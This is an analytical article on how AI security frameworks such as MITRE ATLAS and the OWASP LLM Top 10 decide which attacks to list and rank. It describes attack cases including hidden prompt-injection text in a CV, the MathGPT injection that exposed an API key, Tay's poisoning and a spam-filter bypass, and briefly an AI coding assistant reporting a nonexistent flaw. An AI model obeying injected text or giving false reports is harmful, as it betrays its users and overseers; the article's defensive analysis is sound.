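# Listing AI attacks before they are seen, or ranking them by observed exploitation

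## AI security frameworks and the dispute over unseen attacks

An AI security framework is a published catalogue, ranked list, taxonomy or rule that names the attacks organisations should defend their AI systems against. Standards bodies, non-profit foundations, legislators and security vendors all write them, and their frameworks name many of the same attacks. Framework writers disagree about when to list an attack, because researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI systems that no criminal is yet known to have used. Some list an attack as soon as someone shows that it can work. Others want recorded harm to determine which attacks are listed, or at least which are ranked highest.

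The disagreement matters more because organisations act on these documents, so listing an attack can affect what auditors ask and what organisations spend money on. One use is threat modelling, in which a team sketches a system and works out who could attack it and where. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends using a framework for this because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) offer their taxonomy as a guide to investment and a basis for planning red-team tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. For audits, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, has published a "crosswalk" that connects its AI guidance to established compliance frameworks. It also runs a directory of the AI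 security market for buyers.

### Four kinds of framework

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains a knowledge base of techniques called ATLAS. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, "tactics" are an attacker's goals and "techniques" are the methods for reaching them. In August 2026 the security company Expel reported in *What is MITRE ATLAS?* that ATLAS had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. ATLAS does not rank them by importance, and it has always covered more than actual crimes. MITRE (2023) described its contents as observations of real attacks together with realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and an older readme file for MITRE's *ATLAS* also included "the state of the possible from academic research". MITRE now labels each technique as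 feasible, demonstrated or realized according to the evidence behind it. Second-hand descriptions tend to omit these distinctions. Expel's page presents ATLAS as a catalogue of real-world attacks, and a reader who takes that literally will assume that criminals already use everything in it.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in software built around large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. The 2026 edition runs from prompt injection in first place to improper output handling in tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Because the list has only ten places, a new entry usually has to replace or absorb an old one, a constraint that MITRE does not face. The list includes both attacks and failings that need no attacker, such as a model giving its user misinformation.

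A third approach is to build a taxonomy from research literature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one as voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). They drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, in a field that had produced more than 11,000 papers in about three and a half years. They divide attacks first by whether the target system is predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative, and then by features such as the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They aim to cover the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks", so they can include an attack that researchers have studied and that works, even if nobody has used it for gain. In places they distinguish demonstrations from real use. For example, they note that researchers demonstrated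 several attacks on commercial malware and email filters, but that these did not lead to attacks in the wild (by real attackers on victims who had not agreed to them). They leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes a list of attacks part of a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical protections of such a system must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The duty does not depend on whether any of these has been used before. The article does not name prompt injection, although a regulator could probably fit it under "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make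 a mistake". The words "where appropriate" presumably give a provider some room to argue that a given attack does not concern its system.

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, keeps the article's wording but sets its starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Providers will then need technical documentation that lets the authorities assess compliance, so the attacks in Article 15(5) will be subject to audit.

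### The attacks and weaknesses in question

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model err. A spammer might blur a logo or respell a few words so that a filter lets the message through. *Data poisoning* is tampering with a model's training data. A spammer might send junk filled with phrases from ordinary business mail, so that a filter trained on it starts to block real correspondence. *Model extraction* means recovering a model's design or parameters, as when a competitor sends a pricing service thousands of queries and builds a copy from the answers. *Prompt injection* exploits applications that combine text from strangers with their own instructions. For example, a job applicant might get a screening assistant to recommend him by hiding "recommend this candidate" in white type in his CV.

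These four attacks are AI-specific because they work through the model's behaviour. *Excessive agency* is a design weakness in which an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, such as a mail assistant that only needs to read messages but can also delete them. A *conventional flaw* is a weakness that any software can have, such as a chatbot company's customer database that anyone on the internet can open because it has no password.

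The boundaries of these terms are less clear than the examples suggest. For Vassilev and colleagues, prompt injection involves combining untrusted input with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. OWASP's definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is broader. It covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user, so an honest customer could cause a prompt injection with an oddly worded request. The classes also overlap. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions and a mail assistant then deletes a folder, an investigator could classify the event as prompt injection or excessive agency, and the count for each will depend on that choice.

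### Inclusion, ranking and spending

People arguing about frameworks often conflate whether an attack should be listed, how high it should rank, and how much an organisation should spend defending against it. Someone can support listing an attack but think it should rank low and that organisations should spend little defending against it.

There is little doubt that adversarial examples belong on a list of AI attacks. NIST and EU legislators name them, MITRE has techniques for them, and an industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that they occur in practice. The survey gives less support for ranking them high, because it found that threats unrelated to machine learning, including weak access control, botnets and theft of computing resources, still seemed to be the larger concern. It predates the common use of chatbots in business, so it can't establish how these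 threats rank today, but it shows that an attack can be real and still rank below conventional threats.

The spending question has its own arithmetic. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, treat exposure to an attack as its probability multiplied by its cost. They then compare an ordinary model with a "robust" one, which its developers have hardened against adversarial examples. Hardening usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that a successful attack costs as much as any other mistake. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models then break even when

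*z* = *p* × *A*

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. If one input in ten thousand is an attack, the acceptable loss falls below a hundredth of a point. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should look first at other changes to the system's design.

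They allow for exceptions, which are large. A fraudster who tricks a loan model may move the money to a country that will not return it, making the attack cost far more than an honest error. If it costs ten times as much, then by the same comparison a loss of up to about 8.7 points of accuracy is tolerable when one input in a hundred is an attack. A bank and a shop that sorts product photographs could agree that an attack belongs in a framework and still sensibly spend very different sums on defending against it.

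The calculation needs a value for *p*. A firm can estimate *p* from its own logs for an attack that happens every week, but for an attack nobody has yet seen, someone has to supply a judgement instead. Much of the dispute is about whether a framework should rest on such judgements.

### The two positions

The case for anticipatory inclusion, which means listing an attack before any malicious use of it is known, starts with the time it takes to prepare a defence. A framework that waits for evidence of malicious use lists an attack only after it has had a victim. A company that learns about data poisoning from its own first incident may have to trace the bad data and retrain the model, and it may find that it kept no record of where the data came from. Test suites and standards also take time to write. Chang and colleagues complain that regulations address past threats while new capabilities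 keep arriving, and they want a framework to anticipate risks as well as measure them. An incident record describes the systems that people used to run; if few companies had deployed autonomous agents in the years it covers, a lack of attacks on agents is weak evidence that agents are safe. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) call conventional security models essential but say that they miss attack paths particular to AI. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers often have, so a defence that works today may fail against the next technique. Adding an entry to a catalogue, by contrast, takes little effort and commits nobody to a particular budget.

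Those who favour evidence-driven inclusion, which means listing or ranking attacks by their recorded malicious use, argue that security teams have limited money and attention, so time given to an attack nobody mounts is taken from attacks that are under way. A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack is possible under conditions the researcher chose, and those conditions are often generous. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found all six of the attacks it examined relevant in practice, but also found that companies often restrict access to their models and training data more tightly than researchers assume. Real attackers also have little reason to use a sophisticated method when a crude one works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which 100 of 4,600 doubtful samples proved to be adversarial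 examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by the optimisation methods of the research literature. Experts who rank threats by judgement may be ranking what they have recently read about, and a record of incidents is one of the few ways to check their rankings. Until recently that record was thin. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 2026 was the first time in three years of making the list that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. Advocates of this approach also argue that each extra entry creates work, because auditors and vendors will treat it as something to be dealt with. They want researchers to go on publishing whatever they find, but would add an attack to a framework, or raise its ranking, only when somebody starts using it to do harm.

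## What counts as an attack seen in the wild

Anyone who wants to list or rank threats by real attacks needs a rule for what counts as one. In the plain meaning of the phrase, an attack "seen in the wild" has a real attacker and an unwilling victim. This includes a thief who tricks a bank's fraud filter but not a student who fools an image classifier on a university computer. It is less clear whether it includes a crowd of pranksters who force a company to withdraw a chatbot, or researchers who get malicious emails past a live spam filter and then tell the manufacturer. The people who keep catalogues use several standards of evidence, and an event can meet some but not others.

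### How techniques get into ATT&CK

MITRE modelled ATLAS on an earlier catalogue, ATT&CK, which began as an aid to exercises. From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment inside its own corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a list of what intruders do, so MITRE made the first version of ATT&CK in 2013. It published the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques, and by April 2018 there were 219 for business networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), published that July, explains how MITRE chooses them.

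MITRE calls one of its principles empirical use. It draws mainly on public reports about groups suspected of sustained, targeted intrusions. MITRE argues that staying close to incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. It accepts evidence from many sources, including malware samples, conference talks, blogs and social media, but warns analysts not to read more into a report than it contains. If an analyst reads only that malware sent its traffic over HTTP, the protocol of the web, they should not record that it used port 80, the usual port for HTTP, because some attackers use a different one.

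People often conclude from this that ATT&CK contains only behaviour that somebody has observed, which is a mistake. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, incident reports are the main source, but MITRE also uses public research on new techniques "that closely align with what adversaries commonly do", since new techniques often reach real attacks quickly. Strom and colleagues make room for such research in their categories of evidence:

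- *Reported*: public sources describe attackers using the technique.
- *Reported, non-public*: the evidence of use is confidential, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- *Underreported*: attackers are probably using the technique, but nobody reports it, for instance because doing so would expose a sensitive source.
- *Unreported*: no source, public or private, mentions anyone using the technique, though red teams may have published research on it.

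So a technique can enter ATT&CK without any known attacker. MITRE then uses its discretion, considering how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to use it. Strom and colleagues defend this partly because attackers have adopted techniques that red teams published. They also point out that victims never disclose most incidents, and that far fewer intrusions were reported on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. If MITRE had admitted only reported behaviour, the catalogue would have had little on areas with few reports. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, which had a short history as targets when MITRE began to catalogue attacks on them.

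Evidence of use does not guarantee an entry either. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a badly secured web form. Strom and colleagues call the weakness predominant among web applications and knew that attackers used it, but they placed it under a broader ATT&CK technique, the exploitation of public-facing applications, instead of giving it its own entry. They did so because defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way. The number of entries in a catalogue therefore depends partly on how finely its editors divide the subject. MITRE records uses of a technique in the wild under "procedure examples" on the technique's ATT&CK page.

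ATT&CK now partly overlaps with the AI catalogues. Its October 2026 release includes new AI-focused techniques and an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

### From production systems to maturity labels

In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 other organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine-learning systems laid out like ATT&CK. To be included, an attack had to work on a product in actual use. Microsoft described the first entries as vulnerabilities and behaviours that it and MITRE had "vetted to be effective against production ML systems".

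This test depends only on the target, so a researcher's successful attack on a commercial product passes even if no criminal ever tries the same thing. Microsoft nevertheless presented the matrix as "grounded in real attacks" and as a way to organise the techniques of malicious adversaries. The case studies MITRE published with the matrix were more mixed. One described two researchers bypassing Proofpoint's spam filter, and another Twitter users corrupting Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

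The matrix became ATLAS, and MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). These still mixed real attacks with demonstrations, so a reader had to open each case to tell which it was.

MITRE addressed this in September 2025 by giving every technique a maturity level. The table below shows the definitions from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and a count from the July 2026 ATLAS data file. The count covers the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090, about four-fifths of the catalogue. The rest are mostly newer and could shift the proportions.

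| Level | Evidence required | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting | 15 | Inferring whether a person's record was in the training data; running up a victim's AI bill |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | 71 | Indirect prompt injection; poisoning an assistant's stored memory |
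| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident targeting an AI-enabled system | 57 | Training data poisoning; model extraction; jailbreaks |

By MITRE's labels, six in ten of these entries have no known malicious use. Of the 57 that do, 20 carry only the platform label "Enterprise", which MITRE uses for ordinary business systems. These 20 include phishing, stolen accounts and reverse shells (connections that let an intruder control a machine remotely), all of which attackers also use against systems without AI. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since added a filter to the ATLAS website so that users can separate emerging threats from mature ones. Users can now hide attacks that haven't been seen in the wild, or keep them when planning further ahead.

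An attack gets the top label after a single incident, so the labels don't distinguish an attack that happened once from one that happens every day. They also have no equivalent of ATT&CK's "underreported" category. If criminals use a technique but no victim discloses it, the technique stays at "demonstrated", and readers can't distinguish it from one that criminals have ignored. The incident-sharing website announced in MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) may eventually reduce this problem.

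The level also depends on how broadly MITRE defines the technique, so an attack can look proven or unproven depending on which entry someone cites. MITRE labels prompt injection as a whole "realized", along with its direct form, in which the attacker is the user typing to the model. It labels the indirect form, in which the instructions are hidden in a web page or document, only "demonstrated". Crafting adversarial data is also "realized", both as a general technique and when done by hand, but the three optimisation methods that researchers usually study are all "demonstrated".

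Some labels look out of date. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted person's voice or face, as only feasible. Yet the entry cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Probably nobody has yet updated the label on this entry, which dates from April 2026, to match its references. The label might instead reflect the definition of "realized", which requires an incident that targets an AI-enabled system, whereas these criminals deceived people. But phishing in general also deceives people, and MITRE gives it the top label.

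### Eight supposedly real attacks

Before MITRE introduced the labels, Raff and colleagues had gone through ATLAS's case studies to see how many described real attacks. They counted an event as real-world if it met two conditions. It had to happen outside academia, to a business, government or other organisation that did not want it, and the perpetrator had to intend the harm or the risk of harm. They dropped cases for which they could find no other detailed account, as well as cases that relied on human effort alone. They then added some prominent papers that claimed to describe practical attacks, which gave them eight cases in all. They looked for six reasons to doubt the risk in each:

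1. The attacker would have an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Existing measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no full system around the model.
5. Academics simulated real conditions, or even attacked a live product, but without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to do it.
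6. An outsider found the weakness and disclosed it to the victim, who took action. A criminal would have had the means and a motive, but there may be no confirmed case of one using it.

Three of the eight cases were academic work, and Raff and colleagues doubted that any of them would serve a real attacker. In one, researchers copied a machine-translation model by sending it sentences and training their own model on the answers. They did this for one pair of languages, but a commercial service supports more than a hundred languages, so an attacker would have to repeat the process over 5,000 times and could just as well build a translator from scratch. In another, a printed patch on a hat stopped a facial-recognition system from identifying the wearer. The patch worked much less well on other models, and a conspicuous sticker on the forehead would draw attention to someone trying to go unnoticed.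 In the third, a sound played while someone spoke made a voice-verification system accept the wrong speaker. This attack appeared to need a room of known size and contents, with the microphone at a set distance, and a bank could defeat it by accepting calls only from registered phones.

In three other cases, someone found a weakness in a company's system and the company dealt with it. Two of them, the Proofpoint spam filter and an exposed set of facial-recognition data, are discussed below. The third concerned Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning together with a list of harmless programs. Researchers worked out from the product which pieces of text marked a program as harmless. When they added that text to malicious files, Cylance classified the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues took this case seriously because home users can buy antivirus software and take it apart,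 so any criminal could have done the same, and because a hardened model was one of the few workable defences.

The remaining two cases, neither of them research, were a fraud on a Chinese tax office and a 2011 dispute between Google and Microsoft. Google produced evidence that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results by tracking what people searched for in their browsers, which Microsoft denied. None of the six doubts applied to the Bing case, but as Raff and colleagues observe, neither side needed machine learning. The tax fraud is therefore the only one of the eight cases in which criminals plainly exploited a machine-learning system for gain.

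This is a poor yield for a list reputed to be a record of real attacks, but the review also has weaknesses. The first three doubts do not concern whether an attack happened. Better identity checks might have stopped the tax fraud, which is useful to know when deciding what to spend on defences, but the money was still stolen. Raff and colleagues also applied their rule for choosing cases inconsistently. They left out Tay because people had carried out the attack by hand, but kept the Bing case, which did not require machine learning either. Leaving out Tay affects their finding that there were no poisoning attacks by someone with little or no inside knowledge of the model, since Tay is an obvious candidate.

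The review is also old for this field. Raff and colleagues wrote it in 2023, and none of their eight cases involves a large language model. ATLAS had 33 case studies by September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter report that their project has helped add more than 20. The proportion of real attacks in ATLAS could be quite different today.

### Five hard cases

The standards differ most on events that have only some features of a real attack. The table below applies each standard to five such events. MITRE labels techniques rather than events, so the ATT&CK and ATLAS columns show the category of evidence each event would supply.

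| Event | Real attacker, unwilling victim? | ATT&CK category | Worked on a production system? | ATLAS level | Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot | Yes | Reported | Yes | Realized | Left out: human effort only |
| Exposed facial-recognition data | No known attacker | None | No known attack on the model | None | Disclosed weakness |
| Proofpoint spam filter | No | Unreported | Yes | Demonstrated | Disclosed weakness; of little use to an attacker |
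| $77 million tax fraud | Yes | Reported | Yes | Realized | Real, but preventable by other means |
| MathGPT flaw | No known victim | Unreported | Yes | Demonstrated | Not reviewed; would be a disclosed weakness |

If an attack must have a real attacker and an unwilling victim to count, two attacks here qualify. Four qualify under the 2020 matrix's test, and one qualifies under the criteria of Raff and colleagues.

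Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to entertain young adults. It learned from its conversations, so users fed it abuse until it became abusive too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The 2020 case study attributes this to average Twitter users acting together, while a copy of the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* names users of the message board 4chan. Neither group looks much like the organised intruders in ATT&CK, but they meant to do damage, Microsoft had not agreed to it, and the attack worked through the way the model learned. Raff and colleagues had a reason to leave it out, because they wanted to know when a company needs a hardened model, and for Tay they recommend the simpler measure of having a person review the incoming data and approve each new version. The omission is harder to justify if the question is whether data poisoning happens.

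A misconfigured web service left the training data and code of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, open to anyone. An attacker could have copied them, studied the system and worked out how to make it misidentify people, but nobody is known to have done so. Strom and colleagues say analysts should not assume a technique that no report describes. By that rule, the case is evidence only of a conventional flaw. Raff and colleagues come close to the same view when they call it a lapse in basic security. Listing the case as an attack on AI raises the apparent number of such attacks, although the only known fault was a server setting.

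The disagreement over Proofpoint is about what counts as a successful attack. The company's filter added information about its scoring to the emails it processed. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, used this information to build a copy of the filter, then studied the copy to write malicious emails that scored well with the original. MITRE concludes that they bypassed the protection system. Raff and colleagues reply that the model was one of several layers, that the researchers did not attack the others, and that the system as a whole still functioned. The attack succeeded against a production model but, at best, only partly succeeded against a production system, and the 2020 test does not specify which matters.

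A government office in China used facial recognition to confirm who was submitting invoices. Criminals stole photographs of other people, made deepfakes that responded as a live person would, and collected $77 million through tax fraud under the stolen identities. It is less clear what kind of attack this was. A 2023 MITRE fact sheet cited it as an adversarial attack on a facial-recognition system, and the ATLAS technique for evading a model explicitly includes deepfakes. Raff and colleagues also classify it as evasion. However, they define an adversarial example as an input very similar to a normal one, found with a special algorithm, that makes the model classify it differently. The deepfakes do not fit that definition, since the system presumably matched each face to the right person and failed only to detect that no live person was present. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals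 deceive AI systems for money, but much weaker evidence that they use the methods in most of the research on adversarial examples.

The last case represents a large class of findings. MathGPT was an application that used GPT-3, an early large language model, to answer math questions. MITRE reports that prompt injection gave access to the application's environment variables (settings stored on its host computer) and to the key it used to pay for GPT-3. A malicious user could have run up charges on the account or disrupted the service. MITRE describes these harms only as possibilities, and the vulnerabilities were gone after disclosure.

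The standards' most consequential disagreement is probably whether to count such flaws, because researchers disclose so many of them. The argument for counting them is that the target was live, the method worked, and a criminal who got there first could have used it. Raff and colleagues grant that an adversary in such cases would have clear reasons and the ability to attack. Ignoring disclosed flaws would also have the perverse effect of recording a weakness only if criminals used it before researchers found it. The argument against counting them is that disclosures reflect where researchers choose to look. If a hundred people test chatbots for prompt injection and two test spam filters, chatbots will appear to be the greater danger whatever criminals are doing. A disclosed flaw is good evidence that an attack is possible against a real product, which is enough for inclusion under the rules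 of ATT&CK, the 2020 matrix and ATLAS. But it gives little indication of how often the attack occurs, which a ranking by observed exploitation depends on.

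## Ranking by practitioner vote and by incident record

When OWASP first ranked the risks of language-model applications in 2023, there were almost no recorded incidents, so contributors relied on research papers, demonstrations and their own judgement. The risks were mostly theoretical at the time. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs they were purely so, although researchers had already used prompt injection on live products such as MathGPT. The contributors also misjudged how hard some of the risks would be to fix. Wilson recalls that prompt injection then seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can mostly avoid, but he now considers it unavoidable.

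OWASP produced the next edition, numbered 2025 but dated November 2024, in much the same way. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, OWASP ranked the entries in every edition before 2026 by community vote alone.

### The older list for web applications

OWASP had already used a different method for the 2021 edition of its Top 10 for web applications, choosing eight of the ten categories from data contributed by testing companies and others, and two from a survey of practitioners. It kept the survey because contributed data lag behind new kinds of weakness. Researchers need time to find one and toolmakers need time to build a test for it, so years have probably passed before anyone can measure it at scale. One of the two survey entries was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch an address the attacker chooses.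 Practitioners ranked it first in the survey, although testers had found it in relatively few applications, and OWASP placed it tenth on the list.

This is close to the argument for anticipatory inclusion, but OWASP applied it sparingly. Practitioners could get a neglected risk onto the web list, while most of the list came from data. In the 2026 list for language-model applications, practitioners' judgment has more weight than data.

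The data also differ in whether they give a rate. Respan reports that the current web list draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. If testers examine 1,000 applications and find a weakness in 40, its rate is 4%. A public database with 40 records of a weakness gives no such rate, because nobody knows how many applications people checked for it. Neither the rate nor the number of records measures attacks, but the rate corrects for how widely people looked.

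### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

The 2026 edition came out at the start of August and, by the count in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), grew from 46 pages to 122. For the first time, OWASP compared the practitioners' vote with a record of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs gives the fullest account of the method:

1. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.
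2. It built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to read them. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 records, or 86%.
3. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most, as in earlier years.
4. The project combined the two, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one-quarter.

The project leaders favoured the vote because the list is a consensus product and they did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgement. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the incident data to move an entry by a "tier" where perception and evidence were far apart, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

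These reasons support giving the vote more than half the weight, but they don't justify three-quarters over, say, 60%. A noisy year should also matter less as incident records accumulate, so if the quality of those records improves too, OWASP will have less reason to give them such a low weight in later editions.

A larger difficulty is that many of the 7,714 records may not describe attacks. OWASP and much of the coverage call them "real-world incidents", but an entry in a vulnerability database is usually a disclosed flaw, often with no known victim, and an entry in a database of AI harms may describe an accident. None of the accounts gives the number of records that involve a real attacker and an unwilling victim. OWASP has therefore usefully tested its vote against evidence of flaws and harms, but it has not produced a ranking by observed exploitation.

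The incident record and the practitioner vote are also less independent than the method suggests. Practitioners read about well-known incidents before they vote, so the ranking probably counts some incidents twice. Agreement between the record and the vote is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources.

### What moved

The table lists each risk under its 2026 name, with its place in the three main editions. Respan traces the entries back to version 1.1 of the 2023 list, although several have since changed name and scope.

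| Risk | What it covers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or independence than the job needs | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
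| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or components from outside | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data, models or stored documents | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts a service or its budget | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | False output that people or software rely on | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that users do not see | – | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
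| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical search that finds documents for a model | – | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Excessive agency received most of the attention, although it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four, as Citadelo correctly notes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) wrongly calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. The mistake matters a little because the two risks rose for different reasons. Both the vote and the incident record supported the rise of excessive agency. Unbounded consumption, according to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, rose because practitioners gave it more weight as the costs began to appear on their invoices. The largest rise in the first edition to use incident data therefore seems to have come from the vote.

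The ranking also moved about as much before OWASP used incident data as it did afterwards. For the eight risks that appear in all three editions, the average change was 2.25 places between 2023 and 2025, when OWASP used no incident data, and 2 places between 2025 and 2026. Unbounded consumption, previously listed as denial of service, fell six places on judgement alone before recovering four. Some of this movement reflects changes of scope. Even so, this much movement without data gives some support to people who distrust expert ranking.

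An entry in OWASP's list of ten can fall in rank while its risk stays the same or grows. Improper output handling dropped to last place even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code from AI assistants. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent.

Reordering also creates work for users. OWASP's identifiers contain the rank, so LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption now. Respan points out that companies that had matched their tests and security questionnaires to the old numbers have to match them again. They would probably have to do this more often if the ranking followed each year's incidents more closely.

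### What a quarter of the weight can do

The accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan all give the weights, but none gives the formula that turns votes and records into a final order. The simplest candidate would be a weighted average of ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank by vote + 0.25 × rank by record

Under this rule, an entry moves from its practitioner rank a quarter of the way toward its rank in the incident record. A gap of four places moves an entry one place, and smaller gaps matter only when entries are close together. Misinformation fits the rule well. It ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident record. If those ranks were ninth and second, its combined rank would be 7.25, close to the seventh place it received.

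Prompt injection does not fit. Practitioners put it first, but by raw incident count it would have fallen out of the top ten, so its rank by record was eleventh or lower. (The classifiers must therefore have used more than ten categories.) Its combined rank would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure is the entry near the top that had the same rank in the vote and the incident record. If it was second on both, its average rank is 2, and a plain average should have placed it ahead of prompt injection. Excessive agency would also have finished ahead if it was third on both. Since a plain average would have put prompt injection below first place, OWASP must have used another rule.

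The combined ranking may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Ranks discard the distance between entries, so a risk that nearly every voter puts first looks the same as one that wins narrowly. Suppose that prompt injection scored 90 out of 100 in the vote and 5 in the record, while sensitive information disclosure scored 70 and 60. With the vote weighted three times as heavily as the record, the combined scores would be 68.75 and 67.5, and prompt injection would stay first. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 72 in the vote, it would have ranked first instead. Prompt injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the record.

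Slight evidence suggests that OWASP compared scores rather than ranks. Invicti and Respan report that misinformation had the widest gap between vote and record. Prompt injection's ranks were at least ten places apart, so misinformation's ranks would have to be at least that far apart too, which is impossible within a list of ten. Either OWASP compared scores, or practitioners voted on a longer list of candidates and put misinformation well below tenth.

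Alternatively, OWASP may have sorted the entries into tiers and then ordered each tier by vote. This would match the project leaders' remark about moving an entry by a tier, but they said a wide gap could cause such a move, and prompt injection stayed in place despite a very wide gap. The remaining possibility is that the editors looked at the result and decided prompt injection belonged at the top. Invicti comes close to this reading by giving OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason prompt injection kept its place.

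If the editors kept prompt injection in first place, its rank depends on OWASP's explanation of the low count being right, which would not be the case if it came first on scores.

Prompt injection was in little danger of leaving the list under any of these rules, although Invicti says in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it". The vote carried three-quarters of the weight, so even at twentieth in the incident record, prompt injection would have had an average rank of 5.75.

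### Misinformation and the missing attacker

OWASP defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Its case for treating this as a security risk rests on what the output can lead to. A false answer in a chat window may mislead one reader, but in newer systems the same answer can trigger a payment, become part of a program or serve as an instruction to another agent. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might try to fix something that was working.

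In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide to the new edition, Eric (2026) notes that OWASP attributes the failure to the system rather than to careless users. He adds that a summarising tool needs no special permissions to do this kind of harm, because it can invent a passage that somebody then acts on. Limiting what the model can access, the usual remedy for excessive agency, gives little protection here.

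Mend.io interprets the gap between vote and record as evidence that practitioners focus on attackers and underrate failures that can happen without one. The company also says that the most expensive failures in the record happen without an attacker. The reported figures do not establish this, since they measure how often incidents appear in the databases, and a category can have many records because it causes many small losses.

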